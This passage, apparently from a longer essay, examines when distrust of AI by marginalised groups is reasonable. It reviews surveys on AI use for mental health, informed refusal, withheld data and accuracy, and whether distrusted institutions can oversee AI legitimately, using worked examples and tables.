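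Knowles and colleagues call their discussion speculative and don't estimate how many people distrust AI for these reasons. Their argument is about whether distrust is reasonable, not how common it is, so it isn't refuted by the surveys in which Black Americans are no more negative about AI than white Americans.

### Accountability, transparency and fairness

If vulnerable people can reasonably ask for more, developers and deployers need to know what to offer them. Knowles and colleagues propose changing three principles that guidelines for trustworthy AI usually include.

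Accountability normally means that one group of experts shows another that a system meets agreed standards. A proposed addition is stewardship, which means taking care of the people who have made themselves vulnerable. Developers would start from the problems of the most vulnerable people, listen to them, and assess the system with them before and after its release. In Marta's city, developers would talk to tenants without savings before deciding how many wrong decisions are acceptable.

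Transparency usually means disclosing how developers built and tested a system. Knowles and colleagues point out that most people can't evaluate such evidence. The researchers want developers to say what they still don't know and whose views they have heard, and to give the public a real opportunity to reject a system. They also want organisations to accept some vulnerability themselves. A lender could start by publicly acknowledging that it loses customers and damages its reputation when it wrongly refuses loans.

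Work on fairness in AI mostly compares error rates or outcomes between groups. Another proposal is to be humble about whether a program can tell who deserves help, and to use predictions to direct support to people. If a program predicted that a tenant would miss her rent, a caseworker could call to offer help instead of opening a fraud investigation.

Nobody has shown that these changes would make people's trust more accurate, and Knowles and colleagues admit that consulting everyone affected would be difficult and expensive. Directing support to people also doesn't guarantee fairness, since the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined did this and was still biased. They found the bias by comparing groups, so the usual measures of fairness are still necessary.

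### Informed refusal

People who aren't satisfied with what a developer or deployer offers may want to refuse. In *Informed Refusal*, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2016) argues that informed consent needs a counterpart. Researchers usually explain a study in the hope that people will agree to take part. Informed refusal would require institutions to expect many people to decline, make declining safe, and consider people's concerns long before recruiting anyone.

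Benjamin's first case is from a US clinic for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. A lung specialist recommended an inhaler for 15-year-old Destiny Hart. Her grandmother, Sethe Hart, decided they would take daily walks instead, and expected the staff to credit the inhaler when Destiny's breathing improved. Benjamin suggests that this apparent distrust may be trust in something else. Sethe Hart relied on her religious faith and on having seen other children whose poor health she blamed on their treatments.

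Hart's refusal may have been reasonable, but Benjamin doesn't establish whether Destiny needed the inhaler, so we can't tell whether Hart's judgment was accurate or the refusal was in Destiny's interests. Because Hart kept the refusal secret, the doctors could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the treatment. If Hart had felt able to refuse openly, they could have checked how well the walks were working.

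The second case shows that a group can refuse as part of a negotiation, without rejecting science. In 2010 scientists published the genomes of four Khoisan people from southern Africa. The participants had consented and ethics boards had approved the study, but leaders of the San, one of the Khoisan peoples, objected that nobody had approached their councils. At a workshop on genomics in 2013, council members asked for a share of the benefits and for training so that their communities could carry out and question such research. One of them also declined to translate an elder's prayer into English, because most of the English discussion hadn't been translated for the San.

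In the third case, people couldn't safely refuse. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began a trial that used DNA and isotope tests to check where asylum seekers came from. Geneticists said the tests couldn't determine nationality, so distrust of the tests was accurate. Giving a sample was officially voluntary, but caseworkers could count a refusal against an applicant's credibility. A benefits office could create the same problem with AI if it allowed claimants to ask for a human decision but treated the request as a sign of fraud.

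Benjamin warns against treating refusal as good in itself, and notes that people can refuse only what someone has offered them. A loan applicant who doesn't know that a program has scored her has no chance to refuse.

### Whether the question blames the wrong people

Some bioethicists think it is a mistake to ask whether a group's distrust is justified, because the question subjects the group to judgment. In *Is Trust Enough?* (2022), Yolonda Wilson objects to questions like "Why don't Black people trust vaccines?" She finds them insulting because they imply that something is wrong with Black people rather than with the conditions they live in. They also ignore what health care institutions have done, and continue to do, to cause distrust.

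De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, extend this objection to AI. They think debates about distrust of medical AI usually assume that patients are failing to trust someone trustworthy, and they would rather examine what makes an institution untrustworthy. Laura Specker Sullivan (2020), in *Trust, Risk, and Race in American Medicine*, argues that expecting patients from an exploited group to resolve the mistrust would burden them further, and she assigns that responsibility to health care providers.

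The objection is a good reason to be careful with questionnaires such as the Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale, which record what patients believe about hospitals but not how the hospitals behave. A researcher who found high mistrust and recommended a course on trusting doctors would be doing what Wilson criticises. But researchers can study a group's distrust without blaming the group. If nobody had asked Halima's neighbours why they avoid the repair program, the housing office might have concluded that their kitchens were not flooding.

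Wilson also doubts that trust is the answer to the problems Black people face in health care. In *Moving beyond mistrust*, Newman (2022) thinks that even a focus on trustworthiness is too narrow, because it reduces the issue to relationships between medical institutions and particular communities. In the housing example, Halima would benefit from shorter waiting times for Somali families even if she never trusted the office. If she came to trust it while the waits stayed the same, her kitchen would still be flooded. This leaves open whether attempts at repair should aim for trust at all.

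### Healthy distrust

Paaßen and colleagues defend "healthy distrust", a careful or negative stance towards a particular use of AI that is partly rational, partly emotional, and appropriate in its social context. A customer who objects to her insurer's risk scores can have healthy distrust even if the program is accurate. They think such distrust can protect people's autonomy. They also think it is useful to anyone who supervises an AI system, because a supervisor who never expected a mistake would have no reason to step in.

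Not all distrust is healthy. One argument, which draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that people can doubt anything but not everything at once, so whoever distrusts one thing has to trust another. A doctor who rejects a program's diagnosis trusts her own experience with the disease. A computer scientist with no medical training might reject the same diagnosis because he notices a flaw in the image and trusts his knowledge of how such programs fail. Someone else may trust news reports about racist AI, or her own experience of discrimination. To judge whether distrust is healthy, one should therefore look at what the person trusts instead.

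This is a useful test of whether distrust is reasonable. Sagal relies on a newspaper that named a real case, while Viktor relies on a video about odd numbers. But the test leaves open whether the newspaper is reliable. Paaßen and colleagues partly address this by requiring that the distrust have some relation to what the technology does. Their definition is less strict, since it also includes the mere intuition that something isn't right. Such an intuition is a good reason to examine a program more closely, but it is weak evidence that the program is harmful.

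They also acknowledge that many people lack the time or knowledge to find a sound basis for distrust, and that others can't act on their distrust because their employer or welfare office requires them to use the system. Distrust also doesn't always improve people's judgement. In research they cite, distrustful people did better than trusting people in unusual situations, where routine strategies work less well. But other work found that a distrustful frame of mind makes people reject correct information as well as making them more alert to false information.

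### Mistaken and harmful distrust

Some beliefs about COVID-19 vaccines are a clear example of people rejecting correct information. *COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance and Beliefs among Black and Hispanic Americans* found that Black respondents were significantly more likely than white respondents to believe that the vaccine was more harmful than the disease, or that it would give people COVID-19. Both beliefs were false, and misinformation may have contributed to them.

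Someone who believes a false claim about a vaccine may still have good reason to distrust the government behind it. *Confidence and Hesitancy During the Early Roll-out of COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that Black Americans' hesitancy was more about the government's motives than its competence. *Strategies That Promote Equity in COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake for Black Communities* recommends that health workers first acknowledge past and present racism as a justifiable reason for mistrust, then offer facts and encourage vaccination. A hospital could respond to distrust of its AI in the same way, by admitting any past mistreatment of patients and correcting false claims about the program.

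People often can't check claims about AI themselves, so they rely on their community's judgement. Larson argues in *Trust, Epistemic Norms, & Vaccine Hesitancy in Black Communities* that generations of mistreatment have produced shared norms in Black communities about how much trust public health institutions deserve. Following such a norm can be reasonable, because it summarises many people's experience. But a norm may be slow to change after an institution improves, and a person who only follows it adds no new evidence for it.

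D'Cruz describes two ways distrust can keep itself going. It perpetuates itself when people interpret good behaviour as a trick. If the housing office began repairing Somali families' kitchens faster, Halima might think it was only trying to avoid bad press. Distrust confirms itself when people who are wrongly distrusted lose the motivation to be trustworthy, because nothing they do seems to help.

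Distrust of a program could also confirm itself, although D'Cruz is writing about people and a program has no motivation to lose. If patients hide symptoms from a diagnostic program because they expect it to fail, it will have less information and make more mistakes about them. The hospital's staff could also become discouraged and stop trying to earn patients' trust. To avoid misreading good behaviour, Halima could decide in advance what would change her mind, such as a year of equal waiting times.

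The moral danger of distrust also depends on who has power. One of D'Cruz's main examples is white Americans' baseless fear of Black men, which can insult those men and exclude them from ordinary public life. A claimant who wrongly distrusts a benefits office can do it far less damage. De Proost and Pozzi describe the philosopher Katherine Hawley's view that wrongly distrusting a friend calls for remorse and an apology, whereas wrongly refusing to rely on an instrument doesn't. By that standard, nobody owes a program an apology, but if Marta wrongly accused a caseworker of lying, she might owe the caseworker one.

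Others can also exploit distrust, as the Pakistani Taliban did after the CIA's vaccination ruse. D'Cruz notes that people stir up distrust of refugees by focusing on dramatic but unrepresentative cases, and someone could do the same with AI failures. Wrongdoing doesn't support every claim about the wrongdoer. The ruse gave Pakistani parents a reason to suspect vaccinators of spying, but it wasn't evidence for the rumour about sterilisation.

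The most serious objection is that distrust can harm the people who hold it. Wang and colleagues cite a vaccine hesitancy rate of 41.6% among Black Americans, compared with 26.3% among American adults overall, and research that attributes higher COVID-19 mortality in minority groups to reluctance to get vaccinated. Reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because there was no vaccine for most of 2020, but refusing an effective vaccine is dangerous even for people with good reasons to be suspicious. *Skepticism the Virtue of Preemptive Distrust* discusses distrust as a "burdened virtue", a trait that helps people cope with oppression but also harms them.

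Paaßen and colleagues consider a similar objection, that healthy distrust could stop people from using beneficial AI. They reply that delaying adoption is worth it for many current uses, given the record of discrimination, surveillance and data theft, and that people need time to decide whether they want a system at all. This is convincing for an insurer's risk scores, which mainly benefit the insurer, but less so for a program that finds tumours doctors miss, because some patients would die during the delay. The size of such losses has to be measured. On the other side, D'Cruz responds to Gandhi's advice that brave people should disdain distrust by asking what right anyone has to be brave on behalf of people in a more precarious position.

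Finally, distrust can be unfair when it extends to systems that differ from the one that failed. D'Cruz cites Karen Jones's observation that distrust easily spreads from one striking case to a whole group. This wrongs innocent members when the group is made up of people, while distrust of a group of programs harms developers who did careful work and patients who miss out on it. Piotr's wariness of his hospital's program is reasonable only until he has good evidence that it differs from the one that failed and works well for patients like him.

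## What distrust means for equal access to AI's benefits

If the program at Piotr's hospital really does find tumours that doctors miss, patients who distrust it could pay with their health. A common argument extends this worry to whole groups:

1. A group that distrusts AI uses it less.
2. Its members therefore miss the benefits.
3. They also contribute less data, so AI systems work less well for them.
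4. The poor results give them more reason for distrust, and the cycle starts again.

The first two steps are enough to make access unequal, but the cycle needs all four. The argument also assumes that people can choose whether to use AI. They can with a chatbot, but usually not with the software a benefits office uses.

### Whether distrustful groups use AI less

People who are wary of AI use it less. Pew Research Center found that 21% of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited. This doesn't show that wariness reduces use, because people may also come to trust a chatbot by using it.

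Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, looked at differences between groups. In early 2021 they asked 2,675 Americans to imagine that their doctor suspected leukaemia or sleep apnoea and wanted a second opinion. Respondents chose between a specialist and a clinic where an AI system would make the diagnosis, at the same cost. After weighting to match the US population, 47.1% chose the AI. Respondents whose doctor told them that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists had 48% higher odds of choosing it.

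The table compares each group's odds of choosing the AI with those of white respondents. Both columns of odds adjust for age, income, education and other characteristics, and the last one also adjusts for trust in health care providers, hospitals and AI companies.

| Group | Trusted AI companies | Odds of choosing AI | Odds at equal levels of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 57% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
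| Hispanic | 58% | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Asian | 61% | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Native American | 44% | 1.26 | 1.37 |

In the last column, only the Black and Native American figures differ from the white figure by more than chance would easily explain. An odds ratio of 0.73 means that if 47 of 100 white respondents chose the AI, about 39 of 100 otherwise similar Black respondents would.

Within every group, people who trusted AI companies more were more likely to choose the AI, but this pattern didn't hold between groups. Native Americans trusted these companies least and had the highest odds of choosing the AI. Black respondents were less likely than white respondents to choose the AI even though they trusted AI companies more, so distrust of these companies can't explain the gap, and adjusting for trust widened it.

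Robertson and colleagues suggest that structural racism could explain the gap by sustaining distrust. Their results give this little support, since trust in providers and hospitals had no clear relation to whether people chose the AI. Religion and politics mattered more. People who considered religion important had 36% lower odds of choosing the AI, and conservatives had 35% lower. A group can therefore use AI less for reasons that have little to do with distrust.

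The experiment was also hypothetical and took place before ChatGPT existed. It made both options available at the same price, so it didn't cover the situation of people who can't get an appointment with a specialist at all.

### Why people use AI they have doubts about

That situation may be common in mental health care. *Black adults turn to AI for mental health despite doubts* (Gore, December 2026) reported that Black Americans were turning to AI because of gaps in access to care, though they feared racial bias in the AI.

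In a poll of 1,343 US adults by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 21% of Black adults and 19% of Hispanic adults had used AI for mental health advice in the past year, compared with 12% of white adults. The difference by insurance was larger, at 30% of uninsured adults and 14% of insured adults. Use for physical health advice didn't differ by race or insurance. Word in Black's *The Algorithm May Not See You* (2026) describes uninsured people, particularly Black Americans and young adults, as among the most likely to use AI for both purposes, but KFF's poll supports this only for mental health.

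Other surveys found the same pattern. Gottfried and colleagues found that 15% of Black adults and 7% of white adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* found that Black respondents had about twice the odds of white respondents of using AI for mental health, after adjustment for other characteristics (confidence interval 1.6 to 2.8). *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, which also covered young adults, found that Black respondents had more than five times the odds of monthly use, but this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 1.4 to 21).

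The overall share of people who use AI for mental health is much less certain than the differences between groups. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* found that 35% of respondents used AI to discuss or manage mental health concerns at least one day in a typical week. KFF found that only 16% did so over a whole year, so the two surveys must have reached different people or asked very different questions.

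More than a third of the people in KFF's poll who had used AI for mental health trusted it less than "a fair amount" to give reliable information on the subject. Among people who had entered personal medical information into an AI tool, 65% were concerned about its privacy. KFF didn't report these figures by race, so they don't show how common such doubts are among Black users.

An invented example shows how distrust of AI and use of AI can rise together. Alma has panic attacks and no insurance. A counselling session costs $60 and would be worth $100 to her if the counsellor took her seriously. A chatbot is free, and a good answer from it would be worth $30. She multiplies each value by the chance that the help will be good, then subtracts the cost.

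| | Counsellor | Chatbot | Alma's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% × $100 − $60 = $30 | 80% × $30 = $24 | Counsellor |
| After bad news about both | 70% × $100 − $60 = $10 | 60% × $30 = $18 | Chatbot |
| After the news, if a session cost $10 | 70% × $100 − $10 = $60 | 60% × $30 = $18 | Counsellor |

The news makes Alma trust the chatbot less, but she starts using it then because the news also makes the counsellor less worth the money. If insurance had cut the counsellor's price to $10, she would have kept going despite the same doubts.

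Cost and access matter to some users. In KFF's poll, 19% of people who used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, rising to 32% among those with household incomes below $40,000. Having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment was a major reason for 18%. KFF didn't split these reasons by race either. It did separately report a split by race for people who look for health advice on social media. Among them, 23% of Black adults, 29% of Hispanic adults and 12% of white adults gave the lack of a regular provider as a major reason. AI users may differ by race in the same way, but people may choose a chatbot for different reasons than they choose a video.

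There is also some evidence that distrust of people leads patients toward digital tools. In *Designing Digital Mental Health Tools to Support the Needs of Black Adults*, participants felt they had few chances to talk about their mental health because they worried about racial bias. They were receptive to an automated text-message programme they could use on their own. AlphaGalileo's *Online Racism Associated With Black Young Adults Seeking Mental Health Support* describes a study in which Black young adults who experienced a lot of racism online were more likely to use digital mental health tools, whether or not they had clinically significant anxiety or depression.

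Privacy appeals even to people who distrust nobody in particular. Students in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* valued the chatbots' anonymity, though they valued constant availability most. A person ashamed of her panic attacks might prefer a chatbot to a counsellor she trusts completely.

Users who fear that an AI is racially biased can't easily find out whether it is. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude, 2025) compared four language models, including ChatGPT and Claude, for such bias. Alma can't check for it in ordinary use, because she sees only her own answer and not the one a white user would have got.

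### Whether people who stay away miss out

People lose out by avoiding an AI tool only if it would have helped them. Users generally think AI tools help, and 95% of those who use chatbots for health told Pew Research Center that the information was at least somewhat helpful. But *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* warns that a chatbot people find helpful may still do nothing for their mental health.

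A tool may also help one group less than another. *Designing with Medical Mistrust* (Baseman, Huda and Arriaga, 2026) describes technology being developed to help people with diabetes look for foot ulcers, which can lead to amputation. It cites evidence that the best image-recognition models for this work less well on people of colour. Black patients are also more likely than others to have an amputation instead of a procedure to save the limb. A Black patient who photographs her feet every night and also has a nurse check them would probably gain from such a tool. If she stopped seeing the nurse because the tool found nothing, she could lose a foot, so some distrust of the tool would protect her.

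Heavy use can be a sign of unequal access. In KFF's poll, 42% of people who used AI for mental health followed up with a professional, compared with 58% of those who used it for physical health. Maxwell School's *AI Is Changing How People Seek Mental Health Support*, which appears to describe the same survey as *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, reports that 28% of people who had previously seen a counsellor relied less on human professionals after they began using AI. Some may have found the AI good enough, and others may have run out of money for counselling.

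The rate of AI use is a bad measure of equality. Suppose every member of a poor group uses a chatbot because they can't afford a therapist, while half of a rich group uses one between therapy sessions. In a survey of AI use, the poor group would appear to have better access to AI, even though the rich group has much better access to help.

### Withheld data and accuracy

The third step of the argument is that distrustful groups withhold data, which makes AI systems less accurate for them. Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*, enrolled 230 people from these communities, and 199 completed the survey. About 70% trusted the health care system to treat their medical information with respect, and 64% were comfortable with developers using it to build AI tools. 91% wanted to know if their information was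 used, and 83% thought they should be paid for its use.

The survey had no white comparison group, so these figures don't show that minority patients are less willing to share data than white patients. About half the respondents were Black, but only nine were Latinx and four Indigenous. Nearly three-quarters had at least a bachelor's degree. The respondents came from the lists of an academic medical centre and a research database, which would rarely have included people who distrust researchers.

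Someone who is uncomfortable with sharing data may have no way to refuse. Rinderknecht and colleagues note that AI developers don't need a patient's permission to reuse photos a dermatologist took for her care, as long as identifying details are removed. A patient who objected might have to stop seeing the dermatologist to keep new photos out of the data. Patients who ask to be paid or notified may be willing to share their data on better terms.

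Rinderknecht and colleagues suggest that ignoring patients' concerns could reduce participation in research and so increase bias, but their survey doesn't test this. The damage from refusals should depend on how many records remain and on who refuses. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate how often an operation causes complications in a group of 1,000 patients, and the true rate is 20%.

If a random half of a large group of patients refuse to share their records, the typical error of the estimate may rise only from about 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points. In a group of 40 patients, the same refusal rate would raise it from 6.3 to 8.9 points. Groups with few records therefore lose more accuracy from each refusal.

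The damage is worse if the refusals aren't random. Suppose the 500 patients who refuse are mostly people whom the hospital treated badly, and 30% of them had complications, compared with 10% of those who share. A program trained only on the shared records would estimate the group's risk at 10%, half the true figure. Collecting more records from willing patients would make this wrong estimate look more certain.

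Researchers could test this on a real system by training one version of a program on all the records and another without the records of patients who would prefer to refuse, then comparing the two versions' errors for each group. They would need permission to use the objectors' records, which is awkward, but an independent body could perhaps arrange it.

More data doesn't always solve the problem. Even complete records from every Black patient would not have fixed the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, because it predicted costs instead of illness. Developers can also collect too little data from a group that is willing to share it, and blaming the shortage on distrust would then excuse them.

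### Whether people turn away from a tool that serves some groups worse

The cycle continues only if people notice or hear that a system works badly for them. In *Nteasee*, Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues (2025) asked 672 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa about AI in health care. About three-quarters said they would be likely to trust a health intervention that used AI, and 72% thought AI would probably empower people in their country. But only 33% would still use a tool shown to be less accurate for some group.

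This partly supports the fourth step, since people who are generally trusting may turn away from a tool once they learn it is unequal. The question was about "a group of people", not the respondent's own group, so some may have objected on behalf of others. Other respondents might change their minds if the only alternative were a clinic a day's journey away.

The 50 experts whom Asiedu and colleagues interviewed, including doctors, public health specialists and AI researchers, were more worried about mistrust, ethics and barriers to adoption. Asiedu and colleagues, most of them at Google, conclude that policymakers shouldn't assume the public shares experts' concerns. This conclusion is uncertain because members of the public could take part only if they had finished secondary school, read complex English very well and already knew something about AI. For a farmer who speaks only Kinyarwanda,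 language could be a bigger obstacle than distrust. She might trust AI just as much as the participants did, but she would first need a tool that works in her language.

Outside surveys, patients may not learn that a program is less accurate for them. The cycle could then stop at the third step, leaving a group with bad service and unaware that it has reason to complain.

### Systems people cannot refuse

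Distrust causes different harms depending on whether an AI system is voluntary or imposed. People can turn down a voluntary tool, such as a chatbot or a foot-scanning app, without losing anything else. An imposed system is one that a hospital, insurer, police force or benefits office applies to people who need the institution or live under its authority.

People who distrust an AI can lose a whole service if they can't decline the AI separately, even when it improves the service only a little. Suppose doctors at Dora's hospital find 85 of every 100 tumours on their own and 90 with the help of a program. If Dora could decline the program and still see the doctors, her distrust would lower the chance of finding a tumour from 90% to 85%. But if the hospital uses the program on every X-ray and she stays at home because of it, she gives up the whole 90% chance.

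Whether a system is voluntary or imposed depends partly on where data goes. In the focus groups for *Where is this coming from?*, 24 mothers, pregnant women, clinicians and birth workers discussed an AI tool for questions about pregnancy. The tool would match each question to a document that clinicians had checked. If no document matched, it would not answer but would offer to forward the question to the patient's clinician.

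One participant asked whether a question to such a chatbot might "flag you as doing something problematic or illegal" and lead her doctor to use it against her. Other participants feared that their questions would reach child protective services. A woman with this fear can avoid the chatbot, since nobody would have to use it. But if she also believes that everything in her medical record could reach those services, she may hide things from her midwife or miss appointments, and go without the care that the chatbot was supposed to improve.

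Connecting the tool to her clinic has advantages too. Participants wanted it to help patients write clear messages to their clinicians and find local support. A clinician stressed that it should add to the existing message system, not replace it. The connection that lets a nurse respond to an emergency also lets the clinic see what patients ask, so patients should probably be able to choose whether to send each question.

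Being able to leave also matters to people who mistrust doctors. Baseman and colleagues interviewed 16 residents of subsidised housing in the southern United States, nearly all of them Black and most in their sixties or seventies. Some worried less about doctors because they knew they could switch. In the researchers' wider work at the same buildings, medical mistrust sometimes led residents to make more use of tools for managing their own health, although they might also distrust the institutions that made the tools.

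When the interviewers described an AI system that would help diabetes doctors, several residents said their trust would depend on the intentions of the people behind it. Some thought that a doctor's use of AI would increase mistrust. One asked why someone who had been to medical school would need a computer's help. A clinic that introduces AI to improve care could drive away a patient with this view. If every nearby clinic does the same, she won't be able to avoid AI by changing doctors.

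*Promise or Peril?* (Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington, 2026) describes a related concern among Black adults that they have to trust health care providers to use AI equitably. Patients who can decide what to ask a chatbot still can't supervise what their hospital does with a risk score.

Insurers, police and benefits offices leave people even less choice. Marta could avoid her city's program only by giving up her rent allowance. A customer who distrusts her insurer's risk scores may find that its competitors use them too. Robert Williams could never call the Detroit police again, but they could still compare his licence photo with pictures of thieves.

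The common argument doesn't apply well to systems imposed on people. People who distrust such a system still have to use it for as long as they need the service, so their distrust doesn't show up in its usage figures. Those who give up on the service altogether are no longer counted. Encouraging these people to trust AI also wouldn't address the problem if they have good reason to fear what the institution does with the system's results.

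### What equal access requires

The evidence only weakly supports the claims that distrust is the main obstacle to equal access and that greater trust is the remedy. Black Americans use AI for mental health more than white Americans do, and some of the people with the greatest doubts may have nowhere else to go. Equal access depends more on what institutions offer, and it has at least three requirements.

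The first is availability, which means that people can afford a tool, understand its language and get results about as accurate as everyone else's. A free chatbot that works poorly for a group is only nominally available to it. Developers can check for unequal accuracy by reporting errors separately for each group, which would also show people like the diabetes patients when they need a second opinion.

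People also need to know that an institution uses AI and be able to decline it without a penalty or loss of care, as with informed refusal in research. They should be able to refuse to share data without refusing treatment, so that a patient who wants a diagnosis doesn't have to let a company train AI on her photos.

Patients may be allowed to choose a human doctor but find it hard to do so. In the diagnosis experiment, some respondents read that their doctor recommended the AI clinic to all patients and that a nurse had already confirmed available appointments. They could still ask for a referral to the specialist, Dr Williams, but their odds of choosing the AI were 25% higher. Such a default may help patients if the AI is better. It becomes a problem when asking for the specialist means another phone call and a longer wait, especially for someone who can't take time off work.

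The last requirement is a human alternative of equal quality. If Marta could lose her flat while waiting for a clerk, she has no real choice. The alternative has to be comparable in speed, accuracy and treatment of people from her group. A biased clerk would be no better for Sagal than a biased program. The alternative should also be affordable, or only insured patients like those in KFF's poll will have a choice.

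Offering an equally accurate human alternative to AI is expensive, and it may become impossible where AI is better than any human. If no doctor can match a hospital's diagnostic program, the hospital could still let patients who refuse the program see the best doctor available, and tell them how many more tumours the program finds. It could also have a doctor examine the patient, explain the program's result and take responsibility for the decision. That would satisfy people who want someone to answer for mistakes, though not those who want no AI at all. Offices that only calculate benefits have less excuse for not offering a human alternative, since clerks used to do that work.

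Institutions also can't always let individuals opt out of an AI system. A police force can't let each suspect opt out of facial recognition, and an insurer that excused every high-risk customer from scoring would have little use for the scores. In such cases people can refuse only together, by persuading whoever oversees the institution to restrict or ban the system.

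## Whether distrusted institutions can oversee AI with legitimacy

People who can't opt out of an insurer's risk scores or a police force's facial recognition depend on an overseer to restrict these systems, but they may distrust the overseer too. Halima, who thinks the housing office neglects Somali families, may expect no better from an inspector who works for the same city.

### Legitimacy, acceptance and trust

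Legitimacy can mean an authority's right to make binding decisions, or people's acceptance that it has this right. An authority can have one without the other. People in Tuskegee accepted the Public Health Service's study as a government health programme, but the agency had no right to deceive the men in it. A lawfully appointed food inspector may have the right to close a restaurant even if its customers don't accept that she does.

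Trust differs from both. Suppose Marta takes her city to court for stopping her rent allowance. She distrusts the judge because he has sided with the city in every case she knows of. When he rules against her, she still accepts that the court has the authority to decide, so she appeals instead of ignoring the ruling. She may also trust people who have no authority, such as a neighbour who used to be a lawyer.

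The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people's acceptance of an authority depends heavily on whether they think its procedures are fair. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and the courts, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate, and this perception mattered more than whether they got the result they wanted. Procedures seemed fairer to people who could tell their side of the story and who thought officials were neutral and respectful.

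Marta might therefore accept a ruling from a judge she distrusts if he listened to her and gave his reasons. Tyler's finding is harder to apply to the oversight of AI, because most people never meet an AI overseer and have no hearing where they can speak. Fair treatment can also lead people to accept a bad decision. For example, a city could give every claimant a courteous hearing with an official who has no power to change anything, and some claimants would still be satisfied.

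### Why approval may not reassure people

The problem for a distrusted overseer can be set out as an argument:

1. Oversight is meant to give people a reason to rely on AI systems they can't check themselves.
2. An overseer's approval is evidence of safety only to people who think the overseer would probably have rejected an unsafe system.
3. Some groups have suffered harm from the same governments or companies that now oversee AI or choose its overseers.
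4. Members of these groups may doubt that the overseer would reject a system that is unsafe for them.
5. Approval may therefore give them little reason to rely on the system.

Suppose Marta's city buys a new program for rent allowances, and a city inspector approves it. Before the approval, Marta and Erik both gave the program a 40% chance of being safe. They agree that the inspector approves 95% of safe programs. Erik thinks she approves only 20% of unsafe ones. Marta remembers that the city ignored a known fault for a year, and thinks the inspector approves 90% of unsafe programs. The table shows what each of them would expect if the inspector examined 100 such programs.

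| | Erik | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Safe programs approved, out of 40 | 38 | 38 |
| Unsafe programs approved, out of 60 | 12 | 54 |
| Chance that an approved program is safe | 38/50 = 0.76 | 38/92 = 0.41 |
| Chance that a rejected program is safe | 2/50 = 0.04 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

The approval raises Erik's belief from 0.40 to 0.76 but barely changes Marta's. She would need 29 such approvals, from inspectors whose mistakes were independent, to become as confident as Erik is after one. Neither has reasoned badly. A rejection would affect Marta more, lowering her belief to 0.25. People who consider an overseer too lenient can therefore still treat its rejections as warnings, even if its approvals don't reassure them.

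The step from the third premise to the fourth is open to doubt, because some state bodies have exposed wrongdoing by others. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had discriminated by nationality, and a court and a royal commission condemned Robodebt in Australia. A Dutch parent who distrusts the tax authority has some reason to think better of the data protection authority. But its finding came years after the first demands for repayment, so she might conclude that overseers are honest but too slow to help her.

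### How much people trust companies and governments with AI

*How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most American voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's interest. Gallup also found low trust in businesses' use of AI, at 27%. Trust in governments is somewhat higher. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 47% did not. Across the survey's 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to do so, compared with 37% for the United States.

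There are fewer figures for particular groups, and they don't follow a simple pattern. In the diagnosis experiment by Robertson and colleagues, most minority groups trusted AI companies more than white respondents did, but Native Americans trusted them less.

People also distinguish between parts of a government. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, gave 4,200 US adults descriptions of police AI used by either the local sheriff or the FBI. The AI either predicted crime among the public or looked for misconduct in officers' own cases. Some descriptions also raised concerns about whether the agency had the resources and expertise to use the tool well.

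Participants in the experiment clearly preferred the local sheriff, and were more willing to share personal data or pay taxes for the sheriff's AI. Concerns about resources and expertise made no detectable difference. If people judge overseers the same way, a regulator won't gain much trust by hiring more engineers, even if it needs them. But the experiment was about agencies that use AI, and people may care more about expertise in a body whose whole job is to check others.

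A preference for local control can also hide disagreement. Schiff and colleagues found some evidence that Black Americans were less supportive of predictive policing. A city police force, not the FBI, arrested Robert Williams.

### An experiment on AI in government

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react when they learn what a government risks by handing decisions to AI. They took three risks from principal-agent theory, which studies what can go wrong when someone delegates a task to an agent they can't fully supervise. The risks are that nobody can assess how the AI reaches its decisions, that the state becomes too dependent on the AI to stop using it, and that people can't effectively contest its decisions.

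The researchers recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom from an online panel, matching the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198 after excluding those who had failed both attention checks. Each person read three descriptions of government work, on tax returns, welfare applications and bail. Chance decided which of five versions they read for each:

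- human officials do the work, with delays and some mistakes or inconsistency;
- AI does the work or advises on it, faster and more consistently;
- one of three further versions describes the same benefits and then adds a paragraph about dependency, contestability or assessability.

After each description, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether they could trust the government to act in citizens' interests and make good decisions. They also rated how much the country was losing control over important government decisions, and whether anonymous forces made the decisions that affected their lives.

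| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

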